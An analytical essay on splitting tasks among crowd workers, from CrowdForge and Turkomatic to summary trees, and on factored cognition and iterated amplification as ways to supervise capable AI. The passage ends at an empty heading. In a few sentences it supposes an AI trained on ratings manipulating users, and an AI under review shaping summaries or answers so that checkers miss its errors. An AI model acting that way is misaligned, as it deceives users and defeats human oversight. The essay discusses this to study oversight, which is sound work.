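# What Crowdsourced Task Decomposition Reveals About Supervising AI

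## Why work is split, and how splitting could help supervise AI

Task decomposition, or factoring, means splitting a task into subtasks for different workers and combining their results. Factories and offices routinely work this way. AI safety researchers are interested in a more unusual version, in which workers stay for only minutes, do not know each other and may not know what the whole task is. They hope that people working this way, or trusted AI models in their place, could supervise AI systems too capable for any one person to check.

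Two sets of experiments bear on that hope. From about 2010 onwards, crowdsourcing researchers had strangers on the internet produce articles, plans and software a few minutes at a time. Factored cognition experiments, which began around 2018, directly tested whether people with almost no context can work together to solve hard problems or judge arguments.

### The supervisor's problem

Training an AI system requires some way to tell good output from bad. A program can judge a game of Go by applying the rules, and a person can check the labels on photographs at a glance. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) worried about jobs "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large network, which one person can neither do nor follow closely enough to judge. The results eventually become clear,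 but training cannot wait years for each data point. In practice, developers use a quicker measure that usually tracks what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system trained hard on that measure may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let limited supervisors judge work they could not do or fully check alone. The problem can arise even when the system is not superhuman. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person also falls behind when an AI agent acts faster than anyone can review. A large volume of material causes the same problem. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of a model that condenses 1,000 people's opinions into one statement for the group, where the supervisor has to find out whether the model made up any of those opinions.

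One proposal is to divide the checking. Suppose a city has closed a bridge, engineers have written a 300-page report on it, and an AI system reads the report and concludes that the bridge can reopen to lorries of up to 40 tonnes. A council officer who wanted to verify this would need several days and probably an engineering degree. But the conclusion rests on facts that sit on particular pages, so the officer can ask for those instead:

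- By how much must a test load exceed the permitted load, according to page 12? (Ten per cent.)
- What load did the weakest span carry in the test on page 187? (46 tonnes.)
- Does the repair list on page 240 show any job still open? (No.)

Ten per cent above 40 is 44, the test reached 46, and the repairs are finished, so the conclusion holds. Three strangers could each answer one of these questions in a couple of minutes without knowing that the questions concern reopening a bridge.

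Suppose page 95 mentions that a barge struck one of the piers a week after the test, but nobody asked about that page. The person assigned page 187 reported the figure correctly and had no reason to doubt it, yet the final answer is wrong. This is context loss, an error caused by a worker lacking information held elsewhere in the task.

If a question is still too big for one page, the officer can keep splitting it until a person can reliably judge each piece. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this helps only if each subtask is easier for a person to judge correctly than the original task. Looking up a number easily meets that condition. Judging whether the load test was well designed may not, and I expect any important claim to depend on at least one judgment like that. The approach is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from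 Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Microtask markets

The people who first split work among strangers mostly wanted to get the work done, not to learn how to supervise AI. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known market for this kind of work, a requester (the person who posts the work) offers a small task at a fixed price, and a crowd worker takes it. *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes tasks that take seconds and cites average earnings of about $2 an hour, or less than two cents for a thirty-second task.

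Programmers could order this labour from inside their own software. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) noted that the workers were anonymous and might never meet the people they worked for. Requesters therefore knew very little about the workers and couldn't count on the same person returning for the next piece, so what a worker had learned about the job was usually lost. Kittur and colleagues estimated that 30% or more of submissions on Mechanical Turk might be of low quality. Some workers cheated or did the minimum, but requesters also contributed to the problem by writing unclear instructions.

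Researchers put up with this because it was cheap. In *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) recall someone at a tutorial boasting of annotating their data for less than a hundred dollars, and object that such boasts ignore the ethics of where the labour comes from.

Much professional work consists of parts that depend on each other and call for different skills, so a market in small, identical, unconnected tasks could not supply it. Kittur and colleagues wanted to change that, partly for the workers' sake. They argued that as long as the platforms offered simple piecework, pay would stay low and nobody would build up skills, and they asked whether we would want our own children to work there. They also saw a danger in bringing professional work to the platforms, because splitting skilled work into ever smaller pieces can replace skilled people with unskilled ones.

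Researchers modeled complex crowd work on distributed computing, with each worker acting as a processor. Someone has to divide the job, assign the pieces and move data between them. But processors rarely fail, while a crowd worker can do a poor job and leave with few consequences. Researchers therefore designed workflows that specify in advance the subtasks, their order and what passes between them. Taking a majority vote among independent workers, the usual technique for labels, is of limited use when one worker's output is the next worker's input. In 2013 Kittur and colleagues still found crowd workflows brittle, and most successful on narrow tasks.

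### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, came to decomposition through an interest in supervising AI. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, started from the problem that developers knew how to train a system only where they had a clear metric or could easily give feedback on its output. Ought wanted to know how much thinking people can do in small pieces.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes at a computer can answer many questions, but probably not one about a field of physics they have never heard of. If that person could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with the same abilities and its own fifteen minutes, the copies would provide up to 25 hours of work. If each copy could also delegate to 100 copies, the second layer would add up to 2,500 hours, more than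 most people work in a year, though nobody in the structure would think about anything for longer than fifteen minutes. It is not obvious what such a structure could do, or what it could not do however many layers were added.

Factored cognition is the study of whether people or models can do hard thinking through many small, self-contained subtasks. A subtask is self-contained if someone who knows nothing of the larger task can do it correctly. "What load does page 187 give for the test?" is self-contained, but "Does anything on page 187 look worrying?" is not, because the answer depends on what the reader plans to do with the bridge. The hypothesis is roughly that one can solve a complex problem by repeatedly splitting it into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the problem itself. Ought (2018) used the slightly weaker phrase "mostly context-free pieces". Even so, this condition is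 much stricter than the ordinary division of labour, where the people on a team generally know what they are making.

A system of small questions and answers can run any program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used one to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which one can write any computation. After people had worked through two small examples, the system could evaluate every further expression by reusing their recorded steps. It is still unclear whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can come up with the right program. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook looks especially hard to solve this way, because a student who reaches that page has spent weeks learning concepts that someone who works on the problem for only fifteen minutes lacks.

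Factoring is also slow. In late 2018 Ought had small groups, mostly from AI research organisations, answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

### Iterated amplification

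An overhead of that size would ruin most businesses. It matters less for iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, because nobody has to run the full tree of helpers. The method trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the current model to help, and then repeats. Call the person H, the model X, and the two working together Amplify(H, X). There are four steps, which in the 2018 design run side by side:

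1. H takes a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and puts it to X. After a fixed number of such exchanges H writes an answer to the original question. Software records each choice H made.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do, both in choosing subquestions and in turning the subanswers into an answer.
3. H′ takes H's place, and Amplify(H′, X) answers a large number of questions.
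4. X trains on those questions and answers, so that it learns to give directly the answer that the team would have reached.

At first X answers at random and H does all the work. X then learns to answer the easiest questions. H uses those answers to handle slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final X approximates an enormous team of copies of H, without anyone having to assemble that team. The final X no longer needs to split the problem, and may solve it in one step by a method very different from H's.

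Decomposition has to work in steps 1 and 3, where the team must give better answers than X gives alone. If it doesn't, step 4 trains X on answers no better than its own, and progress stops. Christiano and colleagues don't require the collaboration to be efficient. It would be enough for ten copies together to do 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel.

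The 2018 experiments could not show whether people can meet even this modest requirement on real tasks, because they used toy problems and a hand-written program in place of H. The main argument Christiano and colleagues offer is that human organisations often outperform individuals. That seems to me weaker support than it sounds, because members of an organisation know what it is for, talk to each other and may stay for years, while a copy of X sees only a subquestion and the material that comes with it. Splitting also has to help at each level of difficulty, since it is not much use if it helps with easy questions but stops helping at the level where the supervisor needs it.

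Christiano and colleagues consider a hundred-page design document that H has no time to read. They hope that H can still divide a question about its risks into smaller ones, down to questions about isolated facts. For the bridge report, H would have to think to ask about collisions without having seen page 95.

### Doing a task by parts, and checking it by parts

In the bridge example, the workers only tested an answer that the AI system had already given. Ought began with a different job, producing the answer piece by piece, which it called factored generation. In one of its experiments, programmers worked on puzzles in relay, ten minutes each. *What we do and why* (2019) reports that by October 2019 Ought had moved from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation. In factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument. Ought tried this on short arguments about film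 reviews.

Results about splitting up the work of building something do not apply directly to splitting up the work of checking it. Checking is often easier. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to verify each line of it, and one bad step is enough to reject the proof, whereas a group building something must get all the essential parts right. But checking can also be harder, because people who build something together are normally on the same side, while a checker may face an answer that training has shaped to pass checks, with errors in places the checker's questions do not cover.

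Most of the crowdsourcing evidence is about people producing work, but overseeing AI mostly requires checking it. Iterated amplification can use a team for either. In the version above, the team writes answers for X to copy, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would instead use the team's judgements as a reward signal and train X to score well on it.

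### People in place of models

Around 2018, no model could do the open-ended reasoning these schemes require, so researchers had people play the model's role. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* urged collaboration with social scientists, particularly for tasks that machine learning could not yet do.

The time limits were short because a model that imitates human work needs many samples of it, and developers can collect many samples of ten minutes' work but hardly any of ten years' work. A model trained on the ten-minute samples would be somewhat like a worker who arrives with general knowledge, works for ten minutes and forgets everything. The closest equivalent one can hire is probably a person who works for ten minutes and then leaves. Short turns also force people to write down their reasoning, because the next person has nothing else to go on, and a model can train on those written steps.

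Unlike copies of one AI model, crowd workers get bored, cut corners, vary in skill, and can have conflicting interests or disputes over pay. When a crowd fails, the cause may therefore be the workers rather than the splitting. Crowd results can also make splitting look better than it is, because people bring a lot of unspoken understanding to a subtask, and some successes may owe more to that than to the instructions.

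Researchers in factored cognition named two main differences between their work and crowdsourcing. One is who splits the task. On Mechanical Turk, the requester usually decides the split in advance and workers complete the pieces, although Kittur and colleagues already cited a few systems in which workers helped divide the task. In factored cognition, the participants have to split the task themselves, as H does in step 1.

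The other difference is that Wikipedia's contributors can spend years becoming expert in the subject of one article, whereas factored cognition gives each person minutes at most. Mechanical Turk is closer to factored cognition in this respect, although the workers Kittur and colleagues surveyed had each completed thousands of tasks on average. The Mechanical Turk experiments mostly test how much strangers can do in a few minutes after someone who understands the whole job has divided it for them.

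## Dividing a task into pieces

In the first half of the nineteenth century, the astronomer George Airy needed tables that let sailors find their position from the stars. As Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi recount in *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, Airy cut the calculations into steps that needed only arithmetic, logarithms and elementary algebra, and mailed them to young men whom he paid by the piece. Two of them did each calculation, and another person compared their answers. Airy could plan the work this way because he already knew how to compute the tables.

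Writing an article or planning a trip has no such formula, so it is less obvious who should divide the work. A requester can write the whole workflow, leave it to the workers, or share the planning with them. More than a decade after the first experiments, *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024) still counts workflow design among the most critical parts of setting up such work. Two early systems let workers do some of the planning. In CrowdForge (2011), the requester fixed the kinds of subtask and their order, and workers filled in the content. In Turkomatic (2012), workers could write nearly the whole plan.

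### CrowdForge

Before CrowdForge, a team at Carnegie Mellon University asked workers on Mechanical Turk to write encyclopedia-style articles without dividing the job. Smus's *Crowdsourcing articles with mechanical turk* reports that few workers finished, even for high pay. Interviews with workers in Pittsburgh suggested that this was because they were used to very short, repetitive jobs, while an article takes long concentration. The team then put each article in a shared document that several people could edit at once, and paid a quarter for joining and a nickel for each return visit, up to a dollar. This produced articles for under ten dollars. Their quality was low, though it tended to rise with each pass, and workers soon corrected errors that the team had planted.

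Smus then built CrowdForge with Aniket Kittur and others. It takes its structure from MapReduce, Google's method of spreading a computation over many machines, and has three kinds of subtask. For an article about New York City they worked like this:

1. **Partition.** One worker writes an outline, which is just a list of headings such as "History" and "Geography".
2. **Map.** For each heading, several workers each find one fact and give the web address where they found it.
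3. **Reduce.** Another worker turns the facts under a heading into a paragraph.

Software then joins the paragraphs in order. The requester doesn't need to know the headings in advance, because the software creates fact-finding tasks for whatever headings the first worker writes. Kittur's team separated finding facts from writing them up because they judged that researching and writing a paragraph was too much work for one worker in this market.

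The team produced five articles this way. Carnegie Mellon's *Crowd Workers Are Not Online Shakespeares* (2011) reports that the average article took 36 subtasks, cost $3.26 and was 658 words long. The team also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, and these articles averaged 393 words. Fifteen new workers rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia entry on the city scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less, and fewer of them were poor.

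That is an impressive result for three dollars, but the gap in quality is only a quarter of a point, based on thirteen articles about one city, and it barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group articles were also about two-thirds longer, which probably helped their marks for facts. And the people writing alone were working in a market where hardly anyone wants to write an article. The experiment compares two ways of spending three dollars on Mechanical Turk, and a willing writer with an afternoon to spend might have done better than either.

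The same problem affects CrowdForge's other early success, a table comparing cars for an imaginary suburban family that drives two children to school and likes road trips. One worker listed criteria, such as safety and reliability, and another listed cars, such as the Honda Odyssey. The two lists formed the table. Workers then found facts for one cell at a time, and others condensed each cell's facts into a sentence. The table took 54 subtasks and cost $3.70. Kittur's team could not get even one worker to make a similar table alone, although they offered more than they had paid the whole group.

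The team concluded that some complex tasks may be impossible on such markets unless someone splits them up. This seems right, but the obstacle was surely workers' willingness, since someone who can look up the safety rating of one car can look up five. Splitting turned a tedious job into pieces that people would accept. An AI model doesn't need a long job split up before it will attempt it, so splitting will help models only if it makes the work easier to do well.

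### When the outline is bad

Each New York article depended on an outline written by a single worker. One of the five outlines was bad, and it spoiled all the later work on that article. The workers who found facts could not fix the problem by doing their subtask correctly, because they only filled in the headings they were given, and no later step revised the outline.

The team tested a remedy on a different subject, the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article. Twenty workers then each combined three of those outlines into a new one, using any elements they liked but adding none of their own. Other workers compared an original outline with a merged one and chose the one they thought would lead to a better article. They chose the merged outline 61% of the time. Merging was especially good at eliminating weak outlines. Seven of the originals won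 35% of their comparisons or fewer, and no merged outline did that badly.

Kittur's team took this as a sign that merging can work better than voting for the best outline, but they never ran a vote. The best original won 74% of its comparisons against merged outlines, so a vote that reliably picked it would have beaten the typical merger. Three merged outlines did win more than 74% of their comparisons, including one that won 90%. The experiment does show that a person who sees three attempts usually makes something better than a person who starts from nothing, which matters if one bad outline can ruin the job.

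The outline can also wait until there is something to organise. Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh, in *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks*, built a system called MicroWriter that first collects ideas of a sentence or two. Users then label each idea, merge labels that mean the same thing, and check which of the remaining labels fit which ideas. The software groups the ideas by label, and users write a paragraph from each group. Nobody has to guess the structure at the start, but it is fixed once writing begins, because changing it would make finished paragraphs useless.

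MicroWriter's users were 19 people in six groups of co-workers, writing about their own projects. They knew what they wanted to say before they knew how to arrange it. A crowd worker asked about New York has to find the material first, and a heading helps guide the search. Even the co-workers' reports needed some reordering and smoothing afterwards, outside MicroWriter.

Even a good outline doesn't guarantee that its parts are independent. In CrowdForge, five workers could all submit the same fact about Central Park. Showing them each other's facts would help, but they would have more to read and might all follow the first person's lead. One alternative is to have workers go in sequence. The 2023 review *Tasks Decomposition Approaches in Crowdsourcing Software Development* describes a simulation by Jiang and Matsubara in which sequential splitting generally gave better results than parallel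 splitting. This was the review's only direct comparison of the two, and it involved no human workers.

### Turkomatic

CrowdForge's workers chose the headings, but the requester had already decided that there would be headings, then facts, then paragraphs. Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2012, removed that restriction. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls its method "price-divide-solve": a worker who receives a task decides whether to do it or to split it, and workers later merge what others have produced. In simplified form:

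```
complete(task, price):
    show the task and the price to a worker
    if the worker thinks the price is fair:
        the worker solves the task
        return the solution
    else:
        the worker divides the task into subtasks
        for each subtask:
            solution = complete(subtask, price)
        a worker merges the solutions
        return the merged solution
```

Suppose a requester writes one sentence asking for a farewell lunch for twelve people. Ana decides that this is too much work for the price and divides it into "find a restaurant that can seat twelve" and "prepare the invitation". Ben finds a restaurant. Chloe thinks the invitation is still too much work and divides it into "choose a date" and "write the text". Dev chooses a date, Ella writes the text, and Femi merges the two into an invitation. Gus, the seventh worker, then merges the invitation with Ben's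 restaurant, without the requester having written anything more.

Nobody has to know in advance how many levels the job needs. But the procedure ends only if the subtasks get easier, and nothing in it ensures that they do. A worker could divide "write an essay" into "research the subject" and "write the essay", which leaves most of the original job in the second subtask, and the next worker could do the same.

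Turkomatic's designers tried more than twenty kinds of request, and the crowd was only partly successful on its own. Some jobs kept subdividing without end. In others the same subtask appeared more than once, as can easily happen when different people plan different branches. One request used "chairs" to mean people, and workers took it to mean furniture. This last mistake is the most worrying for factored cognition because the work that follows can look orderly. Someone who receives a subtask about furniture has no reason to suspect that the requester meant people.

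Having workers vote on competing plans did not solve the problem. The voters probably knew little more about the request than the planners did, so if most of them also took "chairs" to mean furniture, the vote would confirm the mistake. They also had to judge a plan before anyone had tried it. The CrowdForge workers who compared outlines had an easier job, since most people have read an encyclopedia article and can picture the article an outline will produce. It is much harder to foresee from a list of subtasks that one of them will never end.

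Results improved when expert workers replaced the ordinary crowd. They also improved when the requester intervened, typically three or four times in a job. The requester could watch the plan grow, change a subtask or solution, and send a piece back for another attempt. For someone who wants a travel plan, three or four corrections are worth the small effort. But the improved results are weaker evidence that a crowd can plan, because the corrections came from the one person who knew what the request meant, at the points where the crowd had gone wrong.

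The workers' lack of skill may also explain some of this. *Tasks Decomposition Approaches in Crowdsourcing Software Development* cautions that CrowdForge and Turkomatic dealt mainly with short, badly paid tasks that needed no particular skills. The results with experts suggest that a planner who understood the subject might need less help.

### How small the pieces should be

CrowdForge and Turkomatic changed who did the work as well as how much of it each person did, so they cannot isolate the effect of making pieces smaller. In 2015 Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down*, kept the person the same. They recruited 110 people through a crowd-work vendor, at $3 each, and gave every participant one of three jobs to do both whole and in pieces:

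| Job | Whole | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (42 people) | Add up the ten prices on a receipt | See one price at a time and add it to a running total |
| Sorting (28 people) | Drag seven lines of numbers into order, by how many odd numbers each contains | Compare two lines at a time and pick the one with more odd numbers |
| Transcription (40 people) | Type out about 30 seconds of an audiobook | Type out the same recording in five parts, split at natural pauses |

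Each person also did both versions with interruptions. Eight times, about ten seconds apart, a sum with two-digit numbers blocked the screen until the participant chose the right answer. The order of the four rounds was random.

Working in pieces took longer overall. Cheng and colleagues put the difference at about 42 seconds for adding up a receipt without interruptions, although the regression in the same paper suggests closer to 19. Some of the extra time came from having to type a running total at every line. Transcription did not slow down significantly. People given the whole recording were already pausing it as they went, so they had more or less split the job themselves.

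People made fewer mistakes on all three jobs when the work was split into pieces. For receipts, the regression implies that people got the total wrong about 10% of the time when they did the whole task at once and about 5% of the time when they worked line by line. On average, 77% of participants preferred working in pieces, and participants rated it as slightly less demanding.

The evidence on interruptions is weaker. Interruptions seemed to slow people down when they did a job whole but not when they did it in pieces, though across the three jobs this trend fell short of statistical significance. The slowdown was clear for whole receipts, where losing one's place means starting the sum again. Interruptions did not measurably increase errors in either format.

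In this experiment, which later work often cites in favour of decomposition, the same person did all the pieces in sequence and so never had to work out what a stranger had meant. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* discusses it alongside CrowdForge and Turkomatic. The researchers also knew a correct method for each job and built it into the pieces. The sorting version was quicksort, a standard computer algorithm, with a person making the comparisons. Cheng and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that people left alone choose their own strategies, which tend to be faster and less accurate, while splitting the task makes them follow a good one. This advantage depends on someone already having a good strategy. Cheng and colleagues also doubted that splitting would help with only three lines to sort, because a person can hold three in mind at once.

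Smaller pieces mean more switching between them. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found in *Chain Reactions* that people finished simple writing subtasks faster when the previous subtask was of the same type. So a worker will probably check a date faster after checking another date than after rewriting a sentence.

Alkhatib and colleagues sensibly suggest not splitting a task further once a piece takes more effort to understand than to do. They also note that finer pieces risk losing more context. For instance, workers who edit neighbouring paragraphs separately make them inconsistent. Some jobs reach the limit after very little splitting. A logo designer needs to understand the client and what the client wants, and it is hard to see what part of that understanding the designer could do without.

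### What the requester supplied

Kittur's team also worked with two science journalists, Jim Giles and MacGregor Campbell, to try CrowdForge on a job they thought might be too hard for it, turning a scientific paper into a news story. According to *Testing the Limits of Crowdsourcing* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011), Giles wrote some general questions in advance, such as what was new about the paper and whether its methods had flaws. After that the process was meant to run by itself. Some workers would identify experts and others would find their contact details. Software would email the experts the questions, and more workers would choose quotations from the replies and write the story.

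In practice, dividing the task needed a lot of attention. The team chose a *Science* paper about how social influence affects which songs become popular in an artificial music market. The journalists laid out the parts of a typical science story, from the opening to the implications, and the team designed a small workflow for each part. For the opening, they first gave workers the paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know. This was too much for one subtask. After several attempts, they had workers start from the abstract and showed them another paper's abstract alongside its news opening. The example conveyed what they wanted better than instructions had.

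The description of the experiments was harder to divide into small tasks. Some workers first marked which parts of the paper belonged to which experiment. Others then summarised one experiment each, but they still had to read and understand the whole experiment. The full process took 31 subtasks and 262 contributions from workers, and cost about $100.

Four people, including a professional journalist and the paper's first author, rated the results from 1 to 7. Ratings ranged from 1.25 to 6.25 for the 16 openings and from 1.8 to 4.4 for the eight descriptions of the research. The journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten openings contained the main news, which was that social influence helps decide what succeeds. The journalist pointed out that an editor could fix clumsy sentences as long as the reporting was there.

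Every opening and every description left out an important finding of the experiment, that it was highly unpredictable which songs would become popular. The paper's author remarked that plenty of real reporters had missed this too, and the journalist thought that lay readers might care less about it than researchers do. Having many workers did not help, because they all left out the same thing. Comparing their answers would have shown only that they agreed, so only someone who knew what was in the paper could notice the omission.

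The journalists and researchers supplied most of what made the story possible. They knew what parts a science story has, could find a good example of each, and could tell from a bad result that a subtask was too big and try another version. Turkomatic's requesters did something similar when they intervened to correct a plan. The crowd contributed facts, sentences and sometimes a decent outline, but someone outside it had to judge whether the combined work was what the requester wanted.

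Judging the quality of a short news story is fairly easy. Alkhatib and colleagues found that piecework historically stayed with jobs whose results managers could evaluate quickly and accurately, and struggled with complex work whose quality was hard to measure. A supervisor who divides a very capable AI system's work badly may get no clear sign that the plan needs fixing.

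## How much of the whole each worker sees

Showing each worker more of the whole can reduce context loss, but it also gives them more to read, and jobs are often split to spare people a long read.

Barbara D'Amato's short story *Hard Feelings* illustrates the problem. Two police officers, Bennis and Figueroa, leave a burning flat without a man who is lying on the floor. Figueroa reports that he was cold to the touch and already dead. Bennis remembers him as warm, so their superiors suspect that they left a living man to die. The man had been dead for ten or twenty minutes. He felt warm to Bennis, whose hands were cold from slapping snow onto another man's burns, and cold to Figueroa, who had been feeling her way along a hot wall.

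A worker who sees only the paragraph about the snow will think it is about first aid. It is one of the most important paragraphs in the story, but nobody can tell that without knowing the ending. "How important is this paragraph?" is therefore not a self-contained subtask.

### Summaries up, ratings down

Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, used this story to test whether a crowd can judge importance when no worker reads all of the text. They cut its 4,193 words into 29 passages and had workers on Mechanical Turk build a tree of summaries, starting at the bottom:

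1. A worker reads four passages, summarises them, and picks the one that best represents the group. Four workers do this for every group.
2. One level up, a worker looks at three groups, votes for the best of the four summaries of each, and writes a new summary covering all three. The worker also sees the representative passages, and so still gets a glimpse of the original text.
3. This continues until one summary covers the whole story.

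OpenAI later trained a model to summarise whole books in much the same way. Verroios and Bernstein, however, wanted the summaries mainly as background for a second group of workers, who rate the importance of events from the top of the tree down. Each of these workers takes one point in the tree and reads every summary on the path from the whole story to that point. The worker then describes the most important event in each branch below and rates it from 1 to 7. Having to describe the event first makes it harder to skip the reading. At the lowest level the branches are the original passages, so the person who rates the snow already knows how the story ends.

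These ratings are hard to compare across the tree. One worker may give nothing below 5 and another nothing above it, and people tend to overrate whatever part they have spent time on. Verroios and Bernstein therefore scale each rating by the score of the branch above:

```
child's score = parent's score × (child's rating ÷ highest rating that worker gave)
```

In the paper's example, a worker rates three passages 3, 3 and 6, and the branch that contains them has a score of 0.5. The passages get scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 would have produced the same scores. Each passage's final score is the average over four workers.

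Under this rule, a passage can never score higher than the branch it belongs to. This keeps a dramatic scene in an irrelevant subplot from rising to the top, but it also makes a mistake high in the tree hard to undo. The workers who write the lowest summaries don't know the ending. If they leave out the snow, the workers above may give that branch a low score, and the person who later reads the passage and understands it can only divide that low score among the branch's passages. In the sample rating that Verroios and Bernstein print, however, the snow was among the top five passages for both the tree and the experienced freelance reviewers they hired to set a standard.

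### How well the tree worked

Four freelancers read the story and watched *The Master Plan*, a 104-minute film divided into 30 scenes. Verroios and Bernstein then compared the freelancers' rankings with those of crowd workers under four conditions. The first group rated four consecutive scenes and saw nothing else. The second watched or read the whole work. The third used the full tree. The fourth got the top summary but no downward phase, so they rated four scenes with only an outline of the plot.

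The measure was precision, the share of a method's top scenes that were also among the freelancers' top scenes. For the film, the tree's precision was 200 to 300% higher than that of isolated views when selecting up to eight scenes, and 50 to 100% higher when selecting nine to fifteen. For the story, it averaged about 50% higher when selecting up to eleven passages.

Verroios and Bernstein tested the differences for statistical significance at six scenes, about a fifth of each work. The tree beat isolated views on both works. On the film, it did not differ significantly from having people watch everything, but on the story, people who read everything did better. The downward phase made a significant difference on the film but not on the story, probably because a short summary can mention nearly every important event in a 4,193-word story but has to leave out much of a feature film. For a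 document of a few pages, one shared summary may be all the context workers need.

The results are somewhat less certain than these tests suggest. Verroios and Bernstein collected ten ratings for each item and drew every possible set of four, which shows how much the outcome depends on who does the rating. They did not vary the summaries this way, and assumed that another crowd would write equally good ones. The sample of two works is also small.

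Hiring more people did not make up for lost context when workers rated scenes from the film. When Verroios and Bernstein increased the number of ratings per scene from two to eight, the tree's ranking moved closer to the freelancers', but the ranking from isolated views did not improve. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but it cannot correct for a plot that none of the raters has seen.

### What the tree cost

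Suppose a work has *n* scenes of *T* minutes each, every task goes to *r* workers, and each summary combines *b* branches. Isolated rating takes *Trn* minutes, since each scene needs *r* viewings. With the tree, workers go through all the scenes twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. They also have to deal with the points above the scenes, of which there are about (*n* − 1)/(*b* − 1). Verroios and Bernstein count three scene-lengths of effort for each of these: one to view its representative scene, one to read and write summaries, and one to rate it. Altogether:

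```
minutes of work = T × r × (2n + 3(n − 1)/(b − 1))
```

With 30 three-minute scenes, four workers per task and three branches per summary, isolated rating takes 3 × 4 × 30 = 360 minutes, or $60 at $10 an hour. The tree takes 12 × (60 + 43.5) = 1,242 minutes, or $207. The tree generally costs about three times as much as isolated rating when each summary has close to four branches.

The actual costs for the film were close to this, at $60 for isolated views and $210 for the tree. But paying four people to watch the whole film cost only $80, so ten people could have watched it for the price of the tree. For the story, the tree cost $70, while four complete readings cost $40 and gave better results.

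So the tree is worth its cost only when nobody can take in the whole, or when the answer can't wait for someone to do so. Verroios and Bernstein had such cases in mind, such as a ten-season television series, but they could not measure the tree's accuracy on one because the comparison needed people who had seen everything. The cost per scene stays about the same as the work gets longer, but each tripling in length adds another layer of summaries and another chance to lose a detail like the snow. A supervisor would need trees eight or ten layers deep for material too long for anyone to read, and it is unknown how often trees that deep lose such details.

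Their nearest attempt at that scale was a puzzle of 462,400 words in a 680-by-680 grid. Workers saw small parts of the grid and ticked words that formed a sequence, such as horse, dog, cat, giraffe. The ticked words traced the shape of a letter or digit. These symbols formed a second grid with its own sequences, and ticking those produced a picture of a tennis player. After this upward phase, most of the racket and torso was missing. Workers then rated how much each symbol mattered to the picture, and the racket and torso became much clearer.

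This worked because the draft picture was roughly right. People who fill gaps to match a draft will presumably do the same when the draft is wrong. If the draft had looked more like badminton, the workers might have produced a clear picture of a badminton player. They had no reason to mislead each other, but an AI system under review might. If a supervisor let that system write the summaries, it could influence what every checker looked for.

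### Leaving the outline to software

After working on CrowdForge, Aniket Kittur came to think it was a mistake to fix an article's outline before anyone had looked for facts. "You don't just pick an arbitrary structure and fill-in the blanks," he says in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon account of his next system, the Knowledge Accelerator. The system produces articles that answer questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain or what to do about a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light. No worker sees the whole article, and no human editor makes sure the parts fit together.

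According to Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, workers earned $1 for five to ten minutes of work. They found good web pages, extracted useful passages, grouped the passages by topic, and looked for pictures or videos to go with them. The topics came from the passages, and the software used them to structure the article and create further tasks.

Grouping is the step where a narrow view does the most harm. A person who sees ten passages out of several hundred may invent a category that fits only those ten. *Alloy* (Chang, Kittur and Hahn) describes the program that handles this step. It lets workers sample and search the collection instead of sorting a fixed handful, so they get a sense of what it contains before they name a category. They give a few examples of each category, a machine-learning program uses these to sort most of the passages, and workers then place the ones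 it could not sort well.

The team produced articles on 11 questions, and paid reviewers compared them with the top five Google results and with the web pages the articles cited most. In nearly all cases the reviewers rated the crowd's article significantly higher, even though established experts had written some of the competing pages. Schaffhauser (2016), in *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing*, reports that both exceptions were questions about travel. The researchers attributed this to travel being big business online, which meant that good sites had already collected and arranged the material.

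That explanation is plausible, and it also suggests why the other articles won. An article that combines the best passages from several pages has an advantage over each of those pages, unless somebody has already combined them. The reviewers, who also came from Mechanical Turk, could judge whether a page looked useful, but they were less able to tell whether the advice was right.

The parts of these articles also depended on each other much less than the parts of a mystery story do. Advice to pour boiling water down a drain means the same thing whatever tip comes next. The Knowledge Accelerator put separate pieces of advice in a sensible order, but it did not have to work out whether one piece changed the meaning of another. Even so, an article cost about $100, some thirty times as much as one of CrowdForge's articles about New York. Kittur thought that much of this cost came from turning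 the results into connected prose, and that a plain list would be much cheaper.

### Seeing more at once

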